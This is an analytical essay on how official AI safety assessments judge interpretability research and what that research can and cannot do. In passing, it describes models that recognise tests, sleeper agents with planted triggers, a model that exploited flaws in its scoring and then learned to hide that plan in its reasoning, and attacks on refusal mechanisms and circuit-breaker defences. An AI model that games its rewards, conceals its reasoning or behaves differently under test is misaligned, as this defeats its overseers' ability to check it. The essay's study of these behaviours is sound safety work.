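# How official scientific assessments have judged the readiness of interpretability research

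## What does it mean to call interpretability research mature, and who has judged it officially?

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its outputs. The word also refers to how well people can understand those workings. Most of the research concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It matters for safety because someone who could read a model's internal computation might notice a dangerous tendency that tests of its behaviour had not revealed. Readiness means that researchers can do this well enough for a company or a government to act on the result. Three official or officially convened bodies have published views on that readiness since 2024: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the groups behind the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

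### Why a trained network is hard to read

Engineers choose a language model's structure and training procedure, but they don't write the rules it follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

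A network's developer can inspect every weight and every intermediate result, but these numbers are unlabeled, and a single unit of the network (a "neuron") often responds to several unrelated things. One leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that different concepts share neurons. If that is right, researchers who look at neurons one at a time will mostly be misled, and they first have to separate the overlapping concepts.

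Developers can instead test a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights or internal numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that developers still generally train, evaluate and debug their systems without understanding the internals. Behavioural testing can mislead them if a model behaves differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

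### One refused request, seen from the inside

A chatbot might answer "How do I kill a frozen process?" but refuse to answer "What would kill my neighbour's dog?", even though both questions contain the word "kill".

As the model processes each message, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. The list at one layer might have 4,000 entries. These entries presumably reflect the difference between the two messages, since the model goes on to treat the messages differently. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept such as this difference.

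A sparse autoencoder is one tool for finding features. It is a second network, trained to re-express the 4,000 activations as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a much larger stock, perhaps 60,000:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, and $f_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$ for this particular word. Training usually penalises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of $\sum_i |f_i|$, which pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. A researcher then collects the texts on which a given pattern is strong and tries to name it. If pattern 31,207 is strong on poisonings, threats and the dog message but not on frozen processes, "intent to harm" is a reasonable first guess. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) mentions features found this way for particular people and places,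 errors in code, and descriptions of how to create drugs.

A probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder. A researcher might gather a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless requests, record the model's activations for each, and fit a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate the probability that a request is harmful. The researcher must know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels, but someone must then interpret the features it finds.

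A probe that sorts the messages correctly shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it refuses. To test whether it does, researchers suppress the pattern, run the model again and see whether the refusal disappears. The 2025 Report describes research which found that language models represent the refusal of harmful requests in a simple way that attackers can easily exploit.

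Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the concepts and computations inside the network. For the dog message, a full mechanistic account would trace how the words produced a representation of harm and how that representation led to the refusal. Two other kinds of explanation are easy to confuse with this one. Explainability methods attribute an output to parts of the input, and might report that "neighbour's dog" contributed most to the refusal. That can help a user or an auditor, but it does not explain the steps in between. The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer, might mention harm to an animal, but it is also output and need not reflect how the model reached its decision. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of models that presented a logical argument for an answer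 when they had actually used a hint, such as that the correct option was always "B".

The 2025 Singapore text discusses all three under the heading "interpretability", so the word may refer to any of them in an official document.

### Four meanings of "mature"

People who call this research immature can have quite different complaints in mind.

They may doubt that its descriptions are true. A researcher might label a pattern "intent to harm", for example, when it also responds to crime fiction. Barez and colleagues list known failures of sparse autoencoders, including features that split into several and features that differ when researchers repeat the training from another random start. The second failure casts doubt on whether the tool uncovers the model's own concepts, because those concepts do not change between runs. The same survey argues that the field needs standardised evaluation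 and proposes a framework with five dimensions for evaluating mechanistic claims.

A true description can still have no practical use if a baseline, meaning a method that takes less effort, works just as well. For the dog message, the baseline might be a second language model that reads the text and judges whether the request is harmful. If it catches as many bad requests as the sparse autoencoder does, the autoencoder offers no advantage on this task. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls for decisive evidence that interpretability methods outperform the alternatives with little extra effort, at least where the goal is to build better models, and acknowledges that many lines of research lack it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is more lenient, arguing that a method need not always outperform a competitor because it may offer other advantages when used alongside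 it. That argument is convincing where the two methods miss different cases, which an experiment can check.

Maturity also depends on whether methods work on large models. Some of the field's clearest results come from toy networks, such as small models that learned modular arithmetic. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Extracting a model's features still falls well short of explaining the model. Outside evaluators often have access to a company's model only through an interface that returns outputs, and Bengio notes that this makes it hard for them to interpret the model at all. A method could therefore work on the largest systems but be usable by almost no one except their developers.

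In the most demanding sense, interpretability research is mature when somebody can base a decision on its results, such as whether to release or certify a model. This is the strict meaning of "readiness". Developers and regulators increasingly discuss such decisions in terms of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) explains that interpretability has difficulty supplying one because the argument must show that no dangerous reasoning goes on anywhere inside the model, and the tools may lack the resolution to see it. A researcher who finds a mechanism for deceiving the user, and confirms it by intervention, has a good reason to stop a release, but one who finds no such mechanism has learned much less.

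Research can pass one of these tests and fail another. A probe might beat every baseline at flagging harmful requests without revealing how the model produces refusals, and a complete and correct account of a toy network might have no bearing on any product. Confusing the tests also does political harm. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, while lobbying against AI regulation, claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls that claim false and describes the field's progress as "definite — but ultimately modest".

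### Phrases instead of a scale

Official assessments in other sciences sometimes state how certain their findings are. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns many of its findings one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". According to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses IPCC statements to test language models, these levels are based on the quality and quantity of the evidence and the agreement among experts.

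The passages on interpretability in the January 2025 Report and both editions of the Singapore Consensus use ordinary prose rather than such a grade. The 2025 Report says it is "still unclear whether" the methods will be useful enough to substantially inform training and testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is "unclear if and how much" practical value they add. The 2026 edition also opens each topic with short notes on updates, advantages and challenges, but this format does not include a ranking.

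Official caution does not explain all of this, since the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concludes flatly that existing technical methods are insufficient to prove that systems are safe. Grading is also possible in this field. *Safety Cases* rates arguments from interpretability "weak" to "moderate" for practicality, but "strong" both for how convincing they could be at best and for how well they would scale, a difference that one overall grade would have hidden.

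"Unclear whether" can mean that few people have run the experiment, that many have and the results conflict, or that the results are poor and the writers prefer a gentle phrase. The IPCC rates evidence and agreement separately, which distinguishes thin evidence from disagreement, and the two call for different research. Without those separate ratings, a change of wording between editions is weak evidence that anyone's opinion changed. Readers can learn more from which uses of interpretability a text names and which of the four tests it applies to them.

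### Three bodies, none with power to bind

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific account of AI risk. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver it. AISI hosted the secretariat, according to the UK government's page for the first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition also names Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The Report synthesises existing research and recommends no policies, and its writers have full discretion over the content.

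The Singapore Consensus of 2025 described the Report as "backed by 33 governments", which overstates the governments' role. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, and the Report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it. The panel gave only technical feedback on the 2026 edition. The United States was no longer on the panel's list for that edition, which left 29 countries.

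The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before release, informs policymakers and funds outside research. It reports a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. It gets early access to models by collaborating with the companies, and it describes no power to license or block a model in its account of its own work. Unlike the Report, its research agenda sets out what the institute means to work on, so readers have to infer how ready it thinks a method is. However, the institute does commit money to these priorities.

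The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that Singapore's government convened. A planning committee drafted the first edition, more than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on it in April 2025, and the drafters revised it over several rounds. Contributors took part in their individual capacities. The aim was to record broad agreement about which technical research deserves priority. The 2026 edition, from a meeting with participants from 13 countries, calls itself "not a policy document". A text written by consultation tends to keep the sentences that few people objected to. This is some evidence of agreement, but nobody measured how strongly the participants agreed with any one sentence.

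The main texts, in order:

- **May 2024:** the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, for the summit in Seoul.
- **29 January 2025:** the first full edition of the Report, shortly before the summit in Paris.
- **8 May 2025:** Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the online notice of the first Consensus, twelve days after the meeting.
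- **2025:** AISI's research agenda.
- **October 2025:** the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a short supplement on capabilities. Bengio's foreword explains that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year.
- **25 November 2025:** the Second Key Update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management.
- **February 2026:** the second full edition of the Report, with a narrower scope, for the summit in India.
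- **July 2026:** the second Singapore Consensus, from the meeting of 18–19 May.

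## What did the International AI Safety Report conclude about interpretability?

The International AI Safety Report called interpretability research "nascent" in May 2024 and again in January 2025, when it added that researchers had made some progress. The January 2025 edition also makes more than a dozen separate statements about interpretability across three sections. Some are much more hopeful than others, and the cited studies support some much better than others. One statement contradicts the summary box at the top of its section.

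### The interim verdict of May 2024

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) warns, in one of five highlights near the front, that every technical method for reducing AI risk has limitations. The only example it gives is interpretability, where techniques for explaining why a model produces a given output are "severely limited".

The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report states that developers understand little about how their trained models operate. Interpretability techniques can improve this understanding, but the research is still at an early stage. The report also lists the lack of understanding among the factors that worsen several risks, and notes that experts broadly agree that improving this understanding should be a priority.

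The summary states all of this without qualification, but it reports disagreement about the pace of AI progress, with some experts expecting slow advances, others rapid and others extremely rapid. Either the writers found no comparable disagreement about interpretability, or nobody argued the point in the six months they had.

The interim report's table of contents lists three sections on interpretability: one on transparency, explanations and interpretations, one on analysing and editing a model's inner workings, and one on explaining a model's actions. The January 2025 report lists no separate sections on the subject and moved the material into sections 3.2.1 (technical challenges), 3.4.1 (training more trustworthy models) and 3.4.2 (monitoring and intervention), so readers have to piece together the overall verdict from these sections.

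### What developers know about their own models

The International AI Safety Report gives its bleakest assessment of interpretability, without hedging, in section 3.2.1. According to the summary box, developers and scientists cannot yet explain why a model gives a particular output or what most of its internal components do. In the body text, Bengio compares the current understanding of these models to that of growing brains or biological cells. The engineers of a web search engine, by contrast, can explain what each file of code does and investigate why a particular result came up.

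The passage then makes three criticisms of interpretability tools: they are unreliable and require major simplifying assumptions, they can mislead, and they can fail sanity checks or prove unhelpful in practice. Each criticism has several citations, but the citations are uneven.

For the first complaint, Bengio cites five papers, all by people who were developing sparse autoencoders. The papers document the simplifications, though none is mainly a test of reliability. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations, its performance fell to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the features left out a lot that the model was using. This supports the phrase "major simplifying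 assumptions", but calling the methods "unreliable" needs other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes with the second complaint. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a neuron in an early language model could seem to represent one concept in one collection of sentences and a different concept in another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) found that interventions can mislead researchers testing whether a model relies on a pattern. Altering the pattern can work through a normally dormant pathway, and the researchers then credit the pattern with a role it does not have. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found that autoencoder features that seemed to mean "this word begins with a certain letter" did not activate on some words beginning with that letter, because more specific features had absorbed those cases.

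These three studies justify the word "misleading". Two other works in the same string of citations have little to do with it, because neither tests a technique for reading a language model's internals. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) is an essay on the limits of transparency as an ideal for holding algorithms to account, and the World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis* (2023) reviews AI governance tools.

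The "sanity checks" in the third complaint come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned. Some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps cannot have shown what the model had learned. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers in an image classifier and tried 16 tools of this general kind, which often failed to find them.

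These are good experiments, but they tested explainability methods on image models. Several of the critiques in this passage also date from 2018 to 2021, before the first autoencoder paper it cites, and the failure of an older method is weak evidence about a newer one. The studies by Makelov and Chanin do concern current methods. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) does too, and it found that scores for how well a proposed mechanism reproduces a model's behaviour depend heavily on small experimental choices. The verdict holds up, but fewer studies support it than the long strings of citations suggest.

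One citation doesn't match the claim it is meant to support. Bengio writes that researchers hope to edit a model's behaviour by modifying its weights, and that interpretability tools have "not yet proven useful and reliable for this". He cites *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), an Anthropic study by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues that did not modify the weights. The team turned each of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet up or down while the model was running, and measured the effect on tests of social bias and general ability. Moderate steering shifted some bias scores without much loss of ability, while stronger steering impaired it. Some features also changed scores that they had no obvious connection with. The study better supports the claim it is cited for in Section 3.4.1, that it is "unclear to what extent" current methods are useful and reliable.

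The International AI Safety Report says it is unclear whether interpreting neural networks could ever support a guarantee of safety, because networks spread information over many neurons. Better tools might not remove this doubt. The report cites Hinton's *Distributed Representations* (1984) and a 2013 review that Bengio co-wrote, which establish that networks store information this way. The conclusion about guarantees is the report's own argument. It is plausible, and it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to certify a model by inspecting it.

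### "Still unclear" whether the methods will help

In section 3.4.1, the International AI Safety Report states that it is "still unclear whether" interpretability methods will be useful enough for training and testing. This is the closest it comes to a verdict on readiness.

The International AI Safety Report lists interpretability as the first of three evidence gaps. The second is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate AI outputs. The report uses the word "unclear" for both, and both had early positive results but no proven use. The third gap is quantifying the risk of unforeseen failures, for which there are "no viable technical approaches". The report does not apply this harsher phrase to interpretability.

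The International AI Safety Report adds that there are "preliminary studies" of the question and cites three, two of them on latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them. In the latent version, they push the model's activations towards misbehaviour and train it to behave well anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported that this made language models harder to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests).

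But the method changes the model's activations without interpreting them, and later in the same section Bengio cites the same two papers simply as methods that "operate on the model's internal states". That leaves only one of the three studies as direct evidence about interpretability. Stephen Casper, a member of the writing group, co-wrote the other two, which is unsurprising in a small field.

The Report's reference list already included a better example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by Marks and colleagues. They examined a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They found the features it used, judged which ones concerned gender, and switched those off, which made the classifier rely much less on gender. Here a person's understanding of the internals improved a model, though a small one. The Report cites the study on finding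 features and making edits, but not on whether interpretability can inform training.

### Scaling up automated interpretability

The third preliminary study is also the basis for the Report's most optimistic sentence about interpretability. Finding features produces far more material than people can review, so researchers have tried giving the work to an AI agent with interpretability tools. According to Bengio, the study shows that this is possible on a small scale, and there is "no clear barrier" to scaling it up.

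The study, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham et al., 2024), describes an agent that proposes a hypothesis about what a component of an image model responds to, generates or edits pictures to test it, and then revises it. The agent described neurons and found some of the irrelevant cues that classifiers relied on. It also made mistakes that people had to catch, including favouring evidence that supported its first hypothesis.

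This supports the claim "possible on a small scale", but the claim "no clear barrier" has no citation of its own, and the earlier passage in 3.2.1 suggests a possible barrier. If the tools can mislead a careful researcher, an agent that uses them thousands of times a day will produce misleading descriptions faster than anyone can check them. More computing power doesn't solve that, because someone has to know which descriptions are true, and the Report offers no method for finding out.

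In the same paragraph, the Report suggests that features can guide a search for dangerous behaviour in a model's training data or outputs, at a larger scale than human review alone allows. The main support for this is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, some of them related to deception and dangerous knowledge. They warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without being prone to it. The Report's wording ("can serve as a guide") is barely consistent with that warning.

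In the same paragraph, the Report cites *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), by Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, as an example of automatically identifying features. That is not really what the team did, and the paper would have served better as a caution. The team studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions, and identified components that picked out the correct letter. When they replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, their explanation held only in part.

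### Editing a model

In section 3.4.1, Bengio notes that techniques based on a model's internals can edit the model with less computing power or data than further training would need. However, he writes that these techniques are imperfect, mostly work on very specific kinds of behaviour, and typically have unintended side effects.

The report's word "imperfect" is based on a finding by Hase and colleagues in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). The paper tested an existing method for locating where a model stores a fact. Researchers corrupt the input so that the model gives the wrong answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings the right answer back. Knowing that layer turned out to be almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The edits themselves often worked, but engineers can't assume that knowing where a fact is stored tells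 them how to change it, which is a more troubling problem for interpretability than "imperfect" conveys.

Editing is narrow in the kind of thing researchers can change, even though they can make many edits at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng and colleagues changed thousands of stored facts together, each a simple association such as which sport an athlete plays. Changing "is willing to deceive the user" would be much harder. The only citation for "typically introduce unintended side effects" is a short workshop paper on the robustness of edited networks. The steering study also supports the claim, so it is probably right, but "typically" is a strong word for so little evidence.

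### Attackers and defenders

Knowledge of a model's internals can help someone break its safeguards as well as strengthen them. In the summary box of section 3.4.1, the International AI Safety Report says that better understanding has advanced attacks and defences "without a clear winner". This contradicts the body text, which says twice that attackers still have the advantage, so the box alone gives a more reassuring picture than the full section.

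As an example of research that helps defenders, the Report cites *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), in which Zou and colleagues trained language models to disrupt their own activations when these began to resemble those that accompany harmful output. It also cites the finding that models represent refusal in a simple way, which helps attackers. The Report adds that the defences are not completely robust. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), which is also in its reference list, Schwinn and Geisler broke through the circuit-breaker defence every time by altering the numerical form in which text enters the model.

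That attack requires access to the model's internals, which attackers of closed models lack. Bengio therefore conjectures that if future attacks and defences both draw on interpretability, progress may favour the defenders of closed models.

One weakness of the argument is that an attacker can study a model whose weights are public, find a prompt that defeats it, and try the same prompt on a closed model. How far the conjecture holds depends on how similar the models are internally, an empirical question the Report does not address. Secrecy also keeps out independent evaluators.

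### Monitoring, where the most practical results are

Section 3.4.2 covers systems already in use. According to its summary box, interpretability and explanation methods can help people monitor a model's decisions but can also give misleading insights. The box adds that since May 2024 research "has progressed to begin explaining model behaviours". For research of this kind, the body text cites three autoencoder papers, which mostly show that features exist and that people can name many of them. Explaining a behaviour takes more than that, so these papers support the claim only if "begin" means taking an early step.

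The report discusses interpretability in one paragraph, which warns that asking a model to explain itself can produce misleading answers. Other techniques sometimes help people find faults, and Bengio cites *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) as an example. Ziegler and colleagues built a filter to catch descriptions of injury, then paid people to find passages that it missed. A tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements cut the average time to find one from 20 minutes to 13. Measured practical benefits like this are rare in these pages, though much of the gain may have come from the suggested replacements rather than the highlighting. The paragraph concludes that interpretability methods give only partial understanding, depend on significant assumptions, and need more research to show how useful they are in practice.

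Earlier in the same section, under detecting harmful content, Bengio writes that it is sometimes possible to detect a significant proportion of the internal states involved in harmful behaviour. This clause may matter more for readiness than anything in the paragraph just discussed. One of the studies behind it is Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, and then to misbehave. They built a probe from a few generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using examples of the misbehaviour. The probe separated the dangerous cases from the safe ones almost perfectly.

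Researchers had planted the misbehaviour, which may have made it easier to detect than a tendency that developed naturally. Even so, the result is stronger than "sometimes" suggests. The Report never calls this work interpretability, which is reasonable if the term means human understanding, because a probe does not require that. But a policymaker who searches the document for "interpretability" will find the bleak verdict and miss the best evidence that looking inside a model can already be useful.

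### What reached the summary

The January 2025 edition opens with two pages of key findings and a ten-page executive summary, and most ministers probably read little beyond them. The table below compares those pages with the detailed sections.

| Topic | Detailed sections | Key findings and executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' understanding | Cannot yet explain a given output, or what most components do | Developers "understand little"; inner workings "largely inscrutable" |
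| Quality of the methods | Unreliable, with major simplifying assumptions | "Severely limited" and "nascent", with some progress |
| Misleading results | A stated problem in 3.2.1 and 3.4.2 | Absent |
| Use in training and testing | "Still unclear" | Absent |
| Safety guarantees | Unclear whether interpretation could ever provide them | Only the general point that guarantees do not exist |
| Automated agents | "No clear barrier" to scaling up | Absent |
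| Closed models | Progress may favour defenders | Absent |
| Possible benefits | Evaluating capabilities, diagnosing harms, settling accountability | Managing risks from bias to loss of control |

The summary of the International AI Safety Report makes clear its main verdict, that interpretability was not ready to certify a model. The report sensibly left the most speculative hopes, about automated agents and closed models, to its later pages.

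The summary's more serious omission is the warning that results can be misleading. The detailed sections include both criticisms, but the summary includes only the milder one, "severely limited", which suggests that a tool provides too little information. A government might reasonably require companies to use such a tool anyway, because some information is better than none. But if a tool can lead people to believe that a dangerous model is safe, requiring its use could do harm.

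The summary also goes further than the sections behind it in one respect. It says that being able to explain AI decisions could help manage risks "ranging from bias and factual inaccuracy to loss of control", meaning a future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Neither of the mitigation sections connects interpretability to loss of control. Many researchers do hope interpretability will help with this, and the summary says only that it "could", but the summary should have included the doubt about guarantees when it mentioned the field's most ambitious goal.

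The changes from the interim summary are small. "Severely limited" became "remain severely limited", followed by a new sentence on progress, and "nascent" is now qualified by "despite recent progress". The May 2024 highlights referred to techniques for "explaining" outputs, but in January 2025 Bengio called them "interpretability techniques", which blurs the line between explainability and mechanistic work. The key findings also list six questions where researchers broadly agree that advances would help, including how these models work internally.

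### The updates of 2025 and the 2026 edition

The November 2025 update covered technical safeguards and risk management, the part of the Report that had contained most of the January material on interpretability.

The second full edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has a substantially different team. Of the 28 people in the January 2025 writing group, 13 returned, including Casper, who also worked on the interim report. The newcomers include David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the study of probes and sleeper agents, and Maksym Andriushchenko, who co-wrote the one on circuit breakers. The 2026 team therefore included people with first-hand experience of the more practical uses of a model's internals. Because the two teams overlap, agreement between the editions is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate panels would be.

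The editions differ clearly on a related question, how far behavioural tests can be trusted. In January 2025, Bengio reported an argument that testing could not assure the safety of future advanced agents if they could make long-term plans and tell a test from real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that existing models showed this kind of test awareness. That strengthens the case for pursuing interpretability but doesn't show whether its methods work.

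## What did the Singapore Consensus ask of interpretability, and what changed in its 2026 edition?

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus recommends which research deserves more effort, so it sets goals for interpretability as well as giving an assessment of its progress. The 2025 edition called for scalable techniques that outperform black-box methods at finding and fixing a model's flaws. The July 2026 edition has a more basic "principal goal", which is to learn whether new mechanistic techniques have practical advantages over existing methods.

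### What the contributors agreed to

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft. An eight-member planning committee, including Dawn Song, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, compiled the draft by merging research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and 13 other documents, among them agendas from AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants in the meeting of 26 April 2025 could comment on the draft in writing or in person.

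Neither edition describes a vote or a way to record dissent, so "consensus" mostly means that a topic stayed in the text after participants commented. Even a participant who thought interpretability overrated had little reason to demand its removal, because including it took no money away from anything else. A draft that merges 14 documents also takes on their topics, and researchers who write agendas tend to include their own fields. Including interpretability therefore shows that informed people think it is worth studying, but they could think that and still believe it barely works.

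Doubts about a method in the Singapore Consensus are more informative than endorsements, because participants who work on the method have to accept the wording. In 2025, the participants who work on interpretability included Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, a research lab that builds interpretability tools.

The second edition went through much the same process. All eight planners returned as part of a steering committee of 14, and Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann helped coordinate the writing both times. But fewer than a third of the roughly 100 individual contributors named in 2025 appear again in 2026, and Steinhardt and Schwettmann do not. A new sentence in the second edition may therefore be a deliberate edit by the same drafters, but it doesn't show that the original contributors changed their minds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*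 also acknowledges, in a concluding section that the first edition lacked, that "not all contributors agree" on how to prioritise the research. It doesn't list the disagreements, so a reader can't tell whether interpretability was one of them.

### Interpretability as a kind of verification

The 2025 edition divides safety research into risk assessment, development and control. It places interpretability under development, in the part on verification, which means giving reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification. That part also covers robustness testing, quantitative and formal methods, and research with deliberately flawed models.

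Robustness testing searches for inputs that make a system misbehave, but testers can't be sure they have found them all. Formal verification could in principle rule failures out by proving that a system has some property under certain assumptions. However, Song and colleagues write that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. Ideally, interpretability would help address both limitations by supplying evidence about why a system behaves as it does. That evidence might apply to untested situations without requiring a full proof.

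Song and colleagues describe five strands of this research, and they want something different from each.

Mechanistic interpretability comes first. The Singapore Consensus says that its techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". Researchers might use them to find and alter a model's representation of deception or malice, for example. The techniques might also help check other safety methods, such as "unlearning", in which developers try to remove a dangerous capability from a trained model. A model that has stopped answering questions about pathogens may still have the knowledge, and inspecting its internals might reveal this. The Singapore Consensus describes the research frontier as "scalable techniques that beat black-box baselines" at identifying and addressing flaws.

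"Uniquely" and "beat" are compatible because they apply to different things. Only a white-box method can examine a model's internal states, but many methods can find a model's flaws, including asking it difficult questions. Song and colleagues assert that interpretability offers a unique kind of access, but they treat its advantage in finding flaws as something researchers still have to achieve.

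The second strand, explainability, gets three sentences. Its methods can help diagnose errors and decide who is accountable for a failure, but current tools are "often unreliable".

The third is the faithfulness of chains of thought, where the problem is to preserve something useful that already exists. Song and colleagues describe a system that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then exploited flaws in the scoring of its programming work. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. Training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning can therefore remove the evidence of misbehavior that its reasoning would otherwise provide.

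The fourth strand is training data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to the examples from which the model learned it. If a model tends to resist control, for instance, developers could look for the documents that taught it to do so and leave them out of the next training run. Song and colleagues want these methods to become more efficient and work at larger scales. They also want researchers to predict what data a model would need to learn a particular behaviour.

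The last strand, the study of goals, is the least developed. Researchers can't observe a model's goals directly, and its behaviour is only sometimes consistent with coherent principles. Song and colleagues ask for concrete definitions and measures of goals, along with research into how models develop and represent them. Without a definition, researchers can't test whether a tool detects goals correctly.

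The 2025 Singapore Consensus used the heading of interpretability to cover tools that often fail, a source of evidence that developers might accidentally ruin, and a subject without agreed definitions. It gave no single verdict on interpretability, and none could have been accurate for all three.

### What a safety case would need

According to Song and colleagues, mechanistic techniques could help researchers construct safety cases "if thorough enough". A simplified case shows what that condition requires.

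Suppose a developer wants to argue that its coding agent won't secretly plant security holes. The agent has completed 10,000 test tasks without planting one. A reviewer objects that the agent may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. The developer's interpretability team then searches for internal patterns associated with deception or with recognising a test. The team suppresses any test-recognition patterns, reruns the tasks and finds that the agent still behaves well.

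How far this answers the reviewer depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the agent really was deceptive. Let $p$ be the probability of deception before the search, $d$ the chance that the search detects deception when it is there, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm when it isn't. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability of deception is

$$P = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

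If the probability of deception starts at 10% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a search that detects deception 60% of the time lowers that probability to about 4.5% when it finds nothing. A search that detects it 99% of the time lowers it to about 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why only the second search comes close to settling the question. A "thorough enough" search must therefore have a high detection rate, $d$, that the developer can demonstrate.

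The last part of the 2025 verification section matters for interpretability because $d$ can only be measured on a model whose true tendencies are known. It covers "model organisms", AI systems in which researchers deliberately create a known problem, as with the sleeper agents, so that they can check whether a safety method finds it. Song and colleagues cite a survey that found too little research of this kind. The resulting estimates of $d$ would be rough, and probably too optimistic because planted flaws may be unusually easy to find, but they would still be useful.

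The demand that interpretability methods "beat" black-box baselines doesn't allow for methods that do worse overall but catch different cases. If a second model that reads the agent's outputs catches 60% of deceptive agents, an interpretability method that catches only 30% still adds a great deal to the safety case, as long as the second model misses those agents.

### The rewritten section of July 2026

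Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) retitled Section 2.3.3 from "Interpretability" to "Understanding system behavior and cognition". The section now has two strands, mechanistic interpretability and the newly added cognitive science of AI models.

In the 2026 edition, the paragraph on mechanistic interpretability is about as long as it was in 2025. One sentence is unchanged and still states only that these techniques "might be able to" help researchers find and alter representations of deception or malice.

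Most of the rest is new. Bengio and colleagues report that some leading developers have begun to use interpretability to supplement their alignment evaluations and to monitor models while they run. However, they write in the summary box that it is "unclear if and how much unique, practical value" mechanistic techniques offer. They are right not to treat adoption by companies as proof of usefulness, because a company can run an interpretability analysis before a release without learning anything that its other tests had missed.

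The test has also become harder to pass. In 2025 new techniques had to compete with black-box methods, while in the 2026 edition they have to be competitive with "simple mechanistic or black-box baselines". Presumably the simple mechanistic baselines include probes. If so, a sparse autoencoder that flags harmful requests has to improve on a probe as well as on a second model that reads the text. This change is sensible, because if a probe is enough for the task, the benefit comes from access to the model's internals and not from decomposing them into features that people can name.

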